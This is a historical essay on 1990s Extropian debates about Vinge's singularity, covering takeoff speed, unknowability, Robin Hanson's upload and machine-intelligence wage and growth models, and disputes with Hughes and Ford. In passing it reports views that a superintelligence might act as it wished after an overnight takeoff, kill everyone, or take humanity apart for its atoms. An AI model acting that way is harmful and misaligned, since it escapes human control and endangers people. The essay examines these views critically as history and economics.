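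He reasoned in his comment that a cleverer or faster mind makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not necessarily make it grow faster every year. For example, an economy that produces 100 units and grows by 3% a year will produce about 440 after fifty years. If a new tool raises output to 110 at the start and growth stays at 3%, the economy will produce about 480. If the tool instead raises the growth rate to 6%, it will produce over 1,800.

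Whether a one-time gain turns into faster growth depends on how strongly knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. Sandberg discussed this using the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is knowledge and g is a constant. If φ is 1, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year, and a sudden gain raises the level of knowledge but not its growth rate. If φ is above 1, every gain raises the growth rate, and X becomes infinite at a definite date. Sandberg did not expect anything real to become infinite, but he thought an equation like this could describe growth well for a while and then stop applying. He concluded that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

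Hanson accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets bigger. But if so, it had been speeding up for thousands of years, and a further gain in intelligence would only continue the gradual acceleration already visible to historians. He also gave examples of improvement that becomes harder as it goes on. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of extra schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but steadily. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips had kept improving at the same pace because they had also become harder to design.

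Each of these examples contains an ordinary human brain that nobody could speed up or copy. Finney suggested that this was why computers had made so little difference so far, since the world's total computing power was still small beside its total brainpower. If current trends continued, computers would overtake brains within a few decades and later exceed them by thousands or millions of times. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what mattered and it kept growing at its current rate once it dominated the economy, the result would be "maybe a doubling time of every two years". He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, which concerned what might happen a month or even a day after machines woke up. It is too slow for that, but an economy that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year and is 32 times larger after a decade, which almost anyone choosing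 a career would consider fast.

Hanson considered an argument by Yudkowsky the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. In Yudkowsky's argument, researchers double the speed of computers every two years until around 2035, when computers match people and can do the research themselves. The computers' first doubling would take two years and each later one half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Hanson objected that the number of computer researchers had grown for half a century without shortening the doubling time in proportion. He doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

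This is weaker evidence than it looks, because doubling the number of researchers is not the same as doubling their thinking speed. Adding a second reader does not halve the time it takes to read a book, as doubling one reader's speed would. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to illustrate positive feedback, and that the real process would involve nanotechnology, quantum computing, and better as well as faster thinking. None of this deals with the parts of research that are not thinking, such as building a chip factory.

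More's comment focused on delays like that. He was sure that human-level AI would come, the step that most people Vinge met found hardest to believe, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not yet worked out how to raise it. Machines that merely thought faster, he argued, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. They might need years, decades or even centuries to produce something much cleverer than themselves.

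Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He thought that even a sudden superintelligence would change the world gradually, because it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He therefore thought that a single superintelligence would make little difference to the world, though a large number of them could make a great deal.

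Sandberg supported him, commenting that developing advanced technology takes specialists in many fields, so a small group can't easily get far ahead of everyone else. He guessed that the smallest group able to sustain progress by itself was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford likewise expected breakdowns, power failures and angry outsiders, which he called a "resistive term", to slow any group that tried to leave the rest of humanity behind. Vinge answered that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

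The delays More described are convincing for medicines, factories and roads, but less so for work that people already do at a computer. Firms had to reorganise to use the computers of the 1980s because those machines could do only parts of a job. A program that could do the whole job might do a clerk's work without any reorganisation, and its owner could make as many copies as customers would pay for. A Surge might also be harder on workers than a singularity that was over in a week, a possibility More did not discuss. Workers could spend decades in an economy that still had money, employers and rent, where wage forecasts would be both possible and badly needed.

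### Intuition and "Mu"

Vinge was surprised that so many of the comments attacked unknowability, because people he talked to usually doubted that machines could reach human level at all. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for the strong claim, only points that made it seem intuitively right to him. He admitted that some of these depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, particularly analogies with networks of computers.

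Vinge had also been moving towards Hanson's view for five or ten years. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman mind might be similar, with a self-aware part no deeper than a person's and a vast amount of unconscious processing. From the outside it would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He found such a creature fairly easy to imagine.

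Vinge held on to the stronger claim mainly because of what might happen to the self. Mike Lorrey, a member of the list, had suggested that the singularity is only a horizon, which recedes as people grow more intelligent and see further, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that somebody who became superhuman would see it that way, but he thought the word "horizon" suggested that the same people would still be there afterwards, with a new view. He compared the change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child, which it seems odd to describe as simply an improvement to the embryo. If minds could merge and divide like processes on a network, it might be just as odd to say that "we" had moved on to better things.

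That is a good reason to expect a very large change, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could foresee it. A midwife can describe a child's first year quite accurately before the birth, although she can do this because she has seen other children, and nobody has seen an earlier singularity.

Yudkowsky did not soften the claim. His comment consisted largely of what he called facts about the singularity. He said that it happens to every intelligent species that does not destroy itself first, that its final stage might take a fraction of a second, and that human bodies and society would not survive it. He then listed the questions at the centre of the debate. He answered "Yes" to whether the singularity would happen, "No" to whether anyone could avoid it, and "Mu" to what life would be like afterwards. "Mu" is a word from Zen Buddhism that rejects a question instead of answering it.

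His reason was that when people imagine life after the singularity, they change one thing about the present world and leave the rest as it was. What they leave unchanged comes from evolution, everyday physics or the way mortals bargain with one another, and he expected none of these to survive. He concluded that anyone making a claim about life afterwards should be able to program it into an AI that shared none of their assumptions.

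This is useful as a warning. A forecast of wages in 2060 assumes that people still own their labour, that employers keep their contracts and that somebody enforces the law. A forecaster ought to state these assumptions, because a superintelligence might not care about any of them. But Yudkowsky, who had declared the period after the singularity closed to questions, made a confident forecast about it himself in 1998. He wrote that the new minds would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it, so the singularity would be a good thing, even if it meant taking humanity apart for its atoms. He had changed his mind by 2004.

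His "Singularity 2005" T-shirts raise the same difficulty. He explained that 2005 was a target date, not a prediction, but setting a target date for something requires some idea of what it will bring. His prediction was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030, though he would not have been surprised if the singularity came the next day. He told the list that with a Manhattan Project behind him and as much computing power as a human brain, he could build a superhuman AI within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

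Yudkowsky was willing to predict the time before the singularity. He expected progress to accelerate and wealth to rise while the social fabric tore and the danger of war grew, possibly for a generation. He saw it as an advantage of an AI that arrived quickly that it would spare people this stage. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that whether a singularity would happen depended on matters that people could study, such as the progress of computing and how a self-improving AI would develop. What came afterwards depended on assumptions that were not "subject to rational debate", and he added that he didn't ultimately care. In *Singularity Analysis*, written in response to the 1998 comments, he said that he was not trying to advocate unknowability.

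### "Qualitatively less understandable"

During the exchange Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither point implies that life afterwards would be completely unknowable or that the change would happen at a particular speed. But on 15 September Vinge ranked the possibilities and put a very hard takeoff first. His second was that there would be no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their own software.

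On 7 September Hanson welcomed the new wording, writing that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Nine days later he gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He added that Vinge's dramatic views on timing were not part of the concept, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them. This was a little unfair, since Vinge had argued that change would be fast because computers can test plans faster than brains can. But Hanson had already answered that argument, and Vinge had not replied.

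The other contributors did not keep to Hanson's subject. Yudkowsky argued on 11 September that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, so people should debate a specific design for an AI. Hanson answered that he had asked about Vinge's concept precisely to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge would not defend it, Hanson would settle for general agreement that Vinge had never supported it with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it, and that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity". A week later he posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each contributor sees the singularity in terms of his own profession and trusts his own field above all others. Mitchell Porter, another contributor, announced that he had settled several of the disputed questions by flipping a coin,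 including whether a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, to which the answer was yes.

The narrower wording gives a forecaster no reason to stop work. If the future will be harder to understand than the past, she should widen her range of estimates and look for what is least likely to change. Only the stronger word, "unknowable", implies that forecasting is pointless, and several contributors thought it was discouraging people from trying. Sandberg had complained that many discussions ended when somebody said that nobody could predict anything after the singularity, much as a believer might end an argument by calling something the will of God. He was criticizing the Transcension, which he thought the most dangerous of his three meanings because it made people feel helpless. Broderick warned that people who put off thinking about the Spike because it seemed frightening or silly would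 lose their chance to influence it.

Hanson directed Sandberg's complaint at Vinge's vocabulary. He wrote that "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for many intelligent people who cared about the future, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came next. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge did not, but he replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans despite his intuition, and that such speculation was "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft.

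Bostrom also called Unpredictability a mental block, so at least three contributors had noticed the habit. None of them quoted a rebuke or named anyone who had given up on a forecast because of one. The debate was very unlikely to include such a person, since everyone in it had chosen to write about the singularity. Yudkowsky's "Mu" is the nearest example, but he was refusing to discuss any part of life after the singularity, not work in particular. Unemployment hardly came up until Vinge, in his reply to Sandberg, named it as a symptom to watch for. Nobody replied to him that the future of jobs was unknowable.

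## Hanson's forecasts of wages and growth beyond the singularity

Hanson had been forecasting wages beyond the supposed horizon since 1994, when *Extropy* printed his essay *If Uploads Come First*. In it he considered what would happen if intelligent machines proved so hard to design that researchers learned to copy a human brain first. He expected these copies, or uploads, to change the economy so sharply that people could foresee some of the effects, whatever else happened in the meantime.

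### The price of a copied worker

Uploads affect wages mainly through copying. Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. He gave no figures, but suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the computer that runs her costs $10,000 a year, and she thinks life is worth living on $15,000 a year. A copy of her could borrow the money to get started, repay it from wages and still be glad to exist. If she doesn't mind being copied, she can keep making copies until competition for work lowers the wage to about $15,000.

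Other uploads might find this horrible, but refusing to copy themselves would not protect their wages. Hanson's argument required only a few willing uploads, as long as there were enough of them that they could not conspire to keep wages up. Lawyers who wanted more than $15,000 would lose their work even as the number of lawyers rose, and much of the profession might be copies of one person.

He expected wages to fall further after that. Lenders would look for capable people who would accept the least, and copies of those people would come to outnumber everyone else. Over many rounds of copying, the wage would approach the cost of keeping a copy running and productive. Hanson expected uploads to give up only the spending that did not pay for itself, rather than become as poor as possible, because an upload too poor to work well would earn less.

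Ordinary workers would face the same competition from uploads. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. He also expected some delay before uploads displaced workers, since people learn most of a job by working beside others who already do it.

Owners of land, buildings and machines would gain, because cheap labour would let them produce more with the same property. Uploads would also spend part of their wages repaying the loans that funded their creation, and the lenders' shareholders would receive some of that money. Hanson concluded that a person with a good spread of assets could "stop working, yet get richer and richer."

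Uploads are an easier case for a forecaster than the one Vinge had in mind. They have human motives, and a fast one is only what Vinge called weakly superhuman, so economists' knowledge of how people borrow, compete and choose work should still be useful. Hanson also saw a limit, though a later one than Vinge's. He found it "particularly hard to project beyond" the point at which engineers could build human-level AI cheaply or substantially redesign copied minds.

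### When machines stop helping and start replacing

Hanson's 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, covers any machine that can do a person's job, including an upload. Economists had recognised since 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about machinery, that such machines could have dramatic effects on wages. Yet machines seemed mostly to have raised the demand for skilled workers. Hanson wanted a single model that could produce both outcomes. It starts from a standard equation for output:

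Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is the economy's annual output, and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output.

Hanson changed the labour term to L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can replace them. Adding ordinary computers (M) makes each worker more valuable, because the equation multiplies M by L. Adding a machine to U lowers wages, because it increases the supply of labour just as another person would.

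While machine workers are too expensive to build, the human wage is αY/H, so it rises with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, competition ties the wage to the cost of a machine:

W = (I + d) · P

Here W is the yearly wage, P is the price of a machine worker, I is the interest rate investors demand and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. A machine's owner has to earn interest on the purchase and recover the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. If a machine costs $50,000, investors want 45% a year and prices fall by 35% a year, it has to earn $40,000 a year. Two years later, when the same machine costs about $25,000, it has to earn only $20,000, and a human doing the same job can't charge more.

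The model also gives the growth rate of the economy. Before machine workers arrive, it is

g = (a + α·n + γ·d) / (1 − β − γ)

where g is the growth of output, a is the growth of general technology and n is the growth of the human population. Afterwards it becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)·d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

because labour is now something that factories can make, at a price that falls as fast as the price of computers.

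Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology growing by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halving every two years (d ≈ 0.347). The first formula gives (0.01 + 0.00375 + 0.0069) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. The second gives (0.01 + 0.0936) / 0.23, or 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

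After ten years at the faster rate, the economy would be about ninety times larger, and the wage would have halved five times, from $40,000 to $1,250. Someone living on wages would be destitute, while someone who had kept a constant share of the economy's capital would have roughly ninety times the income. The model has no unemployment in the strict sense, because everyone can find work at the going wage, but technological unemployment would appear when that wage was too low to be worth taking.

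The fall in wages depends on machines being able to do everything. Hanson noted that some customers might pay for the status of being served by a real human. If that kept the exponent on human labour at 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would rise with it, by about 30% a year given his other figures. So a fairly small preference for human service would be enough to make wages rise rapidly instead of collapsing. Economists in 1998 could not have measured how strong that preference would be once machines could do the same work almost for free.

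In the simple version of the model, machines also become able to do every job at the same moment. In a second version, Hanson ranked all jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where people have the least advantage, and take over more as they get cheaper. The human wage is proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. Wages can therefore rise for a long time while machines take over more jobs, as long as output per person grows faster than the human share shrinks.

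In one of Hanson's examples, people's advantage over computers is three times as great in the job three-quarters of the way along the line as in the job a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. Output per person would slightly more than double in that time, but the human share of jobs would fall by two-thirds. By his formula, wages would fall by about a quarter.

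In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described the same process with the image that Vinge borrowed from him, in which water rises over a landscape of tasks as machines improve. The jobs on the highest ground, such as gourmet cooking, are the ones people do best. Mass-produced cars put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. He thought wages would be in danger if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small improvement would let machines take over a huge number of jobs at once. He expected uploads to create such a plateau because they would be about as good as people at most things.

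The predicted growth rate depends heavily on how technology improves. For most of the paper, Hanson assumed that it improves at a fixed rate. When he let it improve with production experience instead, reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The same reduction in the fixed-rate version only cut it to 14 years. At 0.24, the experience-based version had no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating. A model this sensitive can show that rapid growth is possible, but it can't be used to predict whether the economy would double every year or every decade.

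Hanson also assumed that investors can build new machines instantly, that machines never wear out and that the economy sells everything it makes. He left out new kinds of jobs, which many people would say kept earlier machines from causing lasting unemployment. New jobs would help workers during the long period when computers can do only some tasks, but much less after that, because a machine that can do any existing job as cheaply as a person could probably do the new ones too.

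### Three economies and a possible fourth

Growth of 45% a year seems absurd compared with the last century's, so Hanson looked much further back. In June 1998 he told the Extropians list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that economic history looked like a sequence of periods, each with its own steady growth rate. He thought the economy might switch within about fifty years to a faster period, with a doubling time of between a month and four years. By March 2000 he had revised the doubling time to "weeks, not years", in a message titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*

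In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the paper behind these messages, Hanson fitted three exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output, beginning two million years ago. He joined the curves with a formula that allows either a sudden or a gradual switch from one to the next. In the fit, the switch from hunting to farming was sudden and the switch to industry was very gradual. His 2008 article uses rounder figures and a much slower growth rate for the industrial economy.

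| Economy | Doubling time in the 2000 paper | Doubling time in the 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

In the 2000 paper, Hanson estimated that the economy doubled about 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next jump is within that range, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson added a third comparison, with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. It gives a similar answer, but he conceded that brain size isn't directly comparable with output.

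Hanson estimated the date of the next switch by counting how many times output doubled in each period. Hunting had lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. Industry had already reached 9.2, so by that measure the switch should have come in 1976 or 1996. Only the brain period, with 16 doublings, gave a future date, 2072. When he assumed a different regularity, he got dates from 2067 to 2120.

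In 2008 Hanson forecast a doubling time of "somewhere from a week to a month" and a transition by around 2075. Neither forecast follows from the figures he gave with it. If an economy that doubles every 15 years speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250, as he suggested, it will double every three weeks to three months. Six more doublings at 15 years each would last until almost 2100. Both forecasts fit better with the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper, so he may have carried them over from it.

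The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of estimates, because they cover only two switches between human economies, and a forecast of the third has to rely on those. The data for the earliest period are especially thin. The doubling time for hunting rests on estimates of ten thousand people two million years ago, half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 B.C., and about four million when farming began. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the early periods "pretty poor" and proposed checking the model against archaeology. The model implied that growth had accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago, without a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, and he cited new finds that seemed to support this.

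Most of the output figures came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated early output from population figures. For recent centuries, DeLong (1998) multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by four to allow for goods that had not existed before, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds two doublings to the industrial period, which matters because Hanson's method depends on counting doublings.

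Hanson tested his curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what followed. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. A simpler version, which added four exponential curves together, predicted 35-fold growth. His preferred three-curve version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of the industrial economy in 2060 instead of 2020.

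In the preferred version, the industrial economy would overtake the older one in 2020, when the whole economy would be doubling about every twelve and a half years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The comparison is rough, because De Long's allowance for new goods makes growth look faster, but growth did not speed up as the curves implied. Hanson's machine-intelligence paper also cited an early version of the work on these curves for a median forecast that the economy would be moving to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025, but that date has passed without such a change.

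Roodman, an economist, described Hanson's approach as unlike anything else in the literature. He pointed out that, taken literally, it implies that farming and industry had already begun among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and were growing all that time but still too small to notice. Roodman's own model does not divide history into periods. The growth rate rises with the size of the economy, subject to random shocks, and output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. He took the infinity as a sign that growth could change greatly in either direction, not as a literal forecast.

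Hanson had rejected an earlier, simpler model of this kind because it fitted his data much worse, with an average error of 10% against 1.7%. Both approaches imply that growth has accelerated over the very long run, but this is not independent confirmation, because both rely on much the same guesses about ancient populations. In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a participant who had written a statistical paper on the question admitted that "the data are so bad" that fancy mathematics might be no more useful than talking it over.

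Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that only a change to human labour would be large enough to bring about a fourth economy, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy. This argument does not depend on the historical growth curves, which would not show what might cause a fourth economy or who would earn a living in it.

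### Shares, taxes and the dispute with Hughes

Hanson's main remedy for people who would lose their wages was to own other assets. In 1994 he advised readers to buy mutual funds and real estate, to look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages and, failing that, to save more. He expected frightened voters to demand a ban on uploads. If politicians had to act, he thought they should instead tax uploads and their copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than without uploads.

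Hanson argued against a ban on uploads, saying that somebody would develop them elsewhere unless every country joined in. He also argued that delay would make the outcome less equal. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few people to upload could fill nearly every job with copies of themselves before anyone else had a chance.

James Hughes read the essay as a celebration of this future. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called it a "dismal, elitist utopia" and wrote that Hanson dismissed the idea of redistribution. Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and answered on the World Transhumanist Association's email list. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007).

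Hanson quoted his proposal to tax uploads to show that he had not dismissed redistribution. He said he had written the essay as a first-year graduate student in economics and, as is usual in the field, had started with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest to analyse. He had been trying to forecast what would happen, and mostly took no position on what should happen. He also denied being a libertarian.

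Hughes replied that Hanson had proposed the tax only for politicians "forced to act by their constituents", which sounded like a grudging concession. Hughes had just heard Hanson present the same scenario in Oxford without mentioning any political remedy. He wanted equality and social security, including a basic income, in the foreground.

Hughes had misreported the essay, which explicitly mentions the tax. His complaint about its emphasis is fairer. Hanson wrote in the essay's abstract that people could do better by accepting uploads "or at worse taxing them", and he wrote far more about how investors could prosper than about what would happen to people with nothing to invest.

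Hanson then asked who should pay whom. A million copies of one lawyer, each living on a few dollars a year, would be very poor individually, but as a family they might be rich. An unemployed human would have a far higher income than any of the copies but would also need much more to stay alive. That human might also have refused the chance to become an upload, who would be cheaper to support. Hanson was inclined to count each copy as a separate person, in which case taxing uploads to benefit humans would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich, as he had observed in a 1994 footnote.

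Hughes at first answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". When Hanson pressed him, he admitted that the status of copies was a serious problem. He suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

They also disagreed about wage laws. Hanson imagined that running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. A man starting a business with 10,000 employees would pay them $1 million a year if he obeyed the law. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would not report him. To stop this, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hanson doubted that any regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times their market level.

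Hughes pointed out that employers already evade minimum-wage laws and that nobody takes this as a reason to abolish them. He was willing to limit how many copies uploads could make, because he thought people who don't yet exist have no right to be created. Hanson thought creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so in his view a law that raised wages by keeping most uploads from existing would prevent a great deal of good. Their disagreement about wages was therefore partly about population ethics. They agreed that wage laws for uploads would need global governance.

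In his closing statement, Hanson complained of a "metaphorical lynching" of the only economist in recent years to study the subject. He said other economists had shown little interest and that he had been advised to drop it for the sake of his career. Hughes remained sceptical but accepted that Hanson had meant to forecast, and asked him to write about how to create a future people would want. The novelist David Brin, whom the journal invited to comment, mostly sided with Hanson. He thought people should understand what would happen without intervention before they prescribed anything. None of the three suggested that the matter was beyond prediction.

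Hanson's remedy of diversifying assets does least for people who have none, such as a labourer who spends all his wages on food and rent. Hughes reminded Hanson of the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day. Hanson's result that human incomes could soar assumes that humans keep a constant share of all capital, and it describes only the average income. Who received the money would depend on the property laws and politics of the time. Support for people without assets would be easy to fund, because if output grew ninetyfold in ten years, as in Hanson's example, 1% of it would equal nine-tenths of the economy's initial output.

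### Would anyone buy the output?

Martin Ford, a business owner and the author of *The Lights in the Tunnel*, criticized the model's economics in *Artificial Intelligence* (Ford 2009). He argued that workers are also customers, so if most wages collapse, spending will collapse too. He expected that businesses without prospective customers would not invest and that their shares would lose value. He thought Hanson's hope that people could live on their investments was circular, because the investments would be valuable only if people had money to spend, and that money would have to come from the investments.

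Hanson replied that Ford's theory was nothing like standard economics. In *Take Both Econ Tech Seriously*, he complained that technologists relied on "intuitive folk economics", just as economists relied on their own amateur forecasts of technology. Arnold Kling, one of those economists, expected computers and robots to be significant but "not paradigm-shifting".

Hanson's model assumes away Ford's problem. Every unit of output goes either to consumption or to new capital, so a slump in spending cannot occur. This assumption is reasonable over a long period, because owners can spend their gains on mansions, research or more machines, and an economy can keep growing while it serves only a few rich customers. It is less reasonable for the first years of a rapid transition, when frightened consumers might cut their spending before anyone had built the new businesses.

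Ford's objection about living standards is stronger. In *Why I Think Robin Hanson is Wrong*, he argued that even if shopping at Wal-Mart became free, many low-paid workers would still struggle to pay for housing and health care. He concluded that most people would eventually need extra income funded by taxes. In Hanson's model, most people also need income besides wages to live well, but he hoped much of it would come from capital they owned.

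Hanson expanded the upload scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still found that the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Hanson remained much more confident about the distant future of work than about its present. When Ford published another book of warnings, Hanson mocked him in *Ford's Rise of Robots* for seeming to think that because robots will eventually take most jobs, they must be taking them now.

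## List arguments that AI would leave no time for mass unemployment

Several members of the Extropians list and SL4 doubted that there would be a period in which machines compete with people for ordinary jobs, as Hanson's wage forecasts assume. They reasoned that a machine able to do most human work could also do AI research, so it would redesign itself and become superhuman before employers had time to lay many people off. They thought it would then either provide for everyone or kill everyone, and people wouldn't be looking for work in either case.

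The argument that AI would leave no time for mass unemployment and the argument that no one can predict what happens after the singularity both lead to the advice to stop worrying about unemployment. But the first is a forecast of how quickly AI will improve, and it could be wrong.

### Paul Hughes and the "snap transition"

Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known defender, at first took mass unemployment seriously. In *The Economy Of Plenty* (1997), he warned the Extropians list that the economy would "either collapse or transform". He guessed that a billion workers could already support all six billion people. The other five billion would have no wages to spend, so the economy would need still fewer workers, and most of humanity would eventually starve.

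He considered paying everyone a "Universal Standard Wage" but expected conflict between people who worked and people who didn't. He preferred to abolish necessary work. A few thousand people would run arcologies, huge self-contained settlements that would keep the whole planet at a minimal standard of living. The existing economy would continue on top of that. He thought this would slow progress towards the singularity but leave "all the time necessary to get it right the first time".

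The following April, Paul Hughes (1998), a self-described advocate of free markets, asked the list for help with five questions that he could not answer without some form of socialism. (He is not the sociologist James Hughes.) In *A Challenge To All Extropians/Free Martketeers* (his spelling), he asked whether any field was safe from automation over the next twenty to thirty years, and whether the safe ones could employ most people. He also asked whether unemployed people without investments would simply die, and whether most people could save enough before machines took their jobs. He pointed out that the young would have had the least time to save, which is also a problem for Hanson's advice to buy assets.

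Dan Clemmensen replied to Hughes the next day that even the most cautious believers expected the singularity before 2030, and that after it "there will be no human economy". He added that savings might not help, because money would be almost worthless if nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) made everything nearly free.

Hughes answered that people who starved to death during the automation leading up to nanotechnology could not benefit from it. He had asked about stage two, the transition, and wrote, "In order to get from 1 to 3 you must pass through 2."

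Clemmensen agreed that the transition was the problem, but he expected a superintelligence to appear "effectively overnight" and then do whatever it wanted, "with unpredictable results". He called this a "snap transition" and contrasted it with the "infinite transition" he thought most economists believed in, where human economics lasts for ever. He granted that transitions of different lengths would cause different economic problems, and rightly asked Hughes how long he expected his to last. Clemmensen believed in both a fast takeoff and a prediction horizon, but only the fast takeoff answers Hughes, because we can't infer anything about the transition from our ignorance of what follows it.

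A few days later Clemmensen concluded that radical political change was pointless, because the transition would be over before such change could do any good. He said people should choose measures that would work quickly and try to bring the singularity closer, so that there would be less time for bad things to happen. Preferring quick results doesn't rule out helping the unemployed, since giving them money helps immediately. But hastening the singularity makes sense only if it is likely to go well, and Clemmensen had admitted that he could not estimate the chance that a superintelligence would invite people to join it.

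Most of the replies to Hughes were about markets. Dan Fabulich argued that unemployment is voluntary, because there is always demand for labour at a low enough wage. He conceded that automation could push the wage so low that "it's not even worth going to work", but expected rising demand, better education and falling prices to prevent this. Peter McCluskey suggested that ten million people who lost their jobs tomorrow could form their own economy, using simple technology and trading among themselves. Hughes agreed that they could, but said this did not meet his challenge to show how markets would make more people prosperous. The workers would also need land and tools, which they would struggle to buy without an income.

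Damien Broderick suggested a guaranteed minimum income, an idea he had taken from the 1960s writer Robert Theobald and discussed in his own book, *The Spike*. Hughes said he had always liked the idea but wanted a solution from the free-marketeers, and complained that after several days none of them had one.

By 17 May Hughes had acknowledged that people on the list had made some good points, such as that customers would still want a "human touch" and that prices might fall faster than wages. He also agreed with Clemmensen that money and work would become meaningless once anybody could replicate anything. But he worried about the years before that, because he doubted that people laid off from shops and factories could all become engineers or programmers.

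### Broderick's article and Burch's doubt

In December 1999 Hanson complained to the list that newspapers were full of articles about the coming century, mostly by people who were not decent futurists. Broderick responded by posting an article he had written for *Chronicles of the Future*, a series in a national Australian newspaper. He predicted that AI would arrive by around 2025 and would "toil for nothing", so that most people in 2050 would not have jobs. They would spend their time on sport, virtual reality and very strange fashions. He told the list he had left out singularities to avoid putting off ordinary readers. Hanson liked the article because it dealt with the big issues, but added that not every futurist had to expect such fast change.

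Greg Burch, another member of the list, also praised it but disagreed with it about work. He thought that any AI able to replace a human would in effect be a human, and that such an AI "won't work for free".

Yudkowsky found this objection "a tad anthropomorphic". He wrote on 12 December that people refuse to work for nothing because evolution removed those who let others exploit them, and that an AI would have no such history. Even an AI that wanted payment might accept very little. It could trade a million hours of its work for an hour of a person's time or a gram of material, if that was all it needed. He expected that simple programs without self-awareness could do most jobs, consulting the higher AI for a few seconds once an hour, and that the rest of humanity could then retire.

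Burch's objection would not have protected jobs even if he had been right about AIs' motives, because competition among copies would push down what an AI could charge, as with Hanson's uploads. Yudkowsky pictured universal retirement, but he did not explain why the wealth produced by an AI that works for almost nothing would go to the people it replaced rather than to its owner.

He ended by arguing that AI would leave no time for mass unemployment. Any AI smart enough to replace a human, "and particularly human programmers", was by definition smart enough to rewrite its own source code, he wrote, "and we all know what happens then".

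A machine that can rewrite a program can't necessarily improve it quickly. If forty programmers took ten years to build an AI, a machine as good as one of them would help only as much as a forty-first programmer, though a thousand fast copies would help much more. The inference in the words "and particularly" is also incomplete, because a machine might replace drivers and shop assistants without being able to write software. If that happened years before any machine could do AI research, people would lose jobs in the interval, however sudden the singularity was when it came.

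### Samantha Atkins asks again

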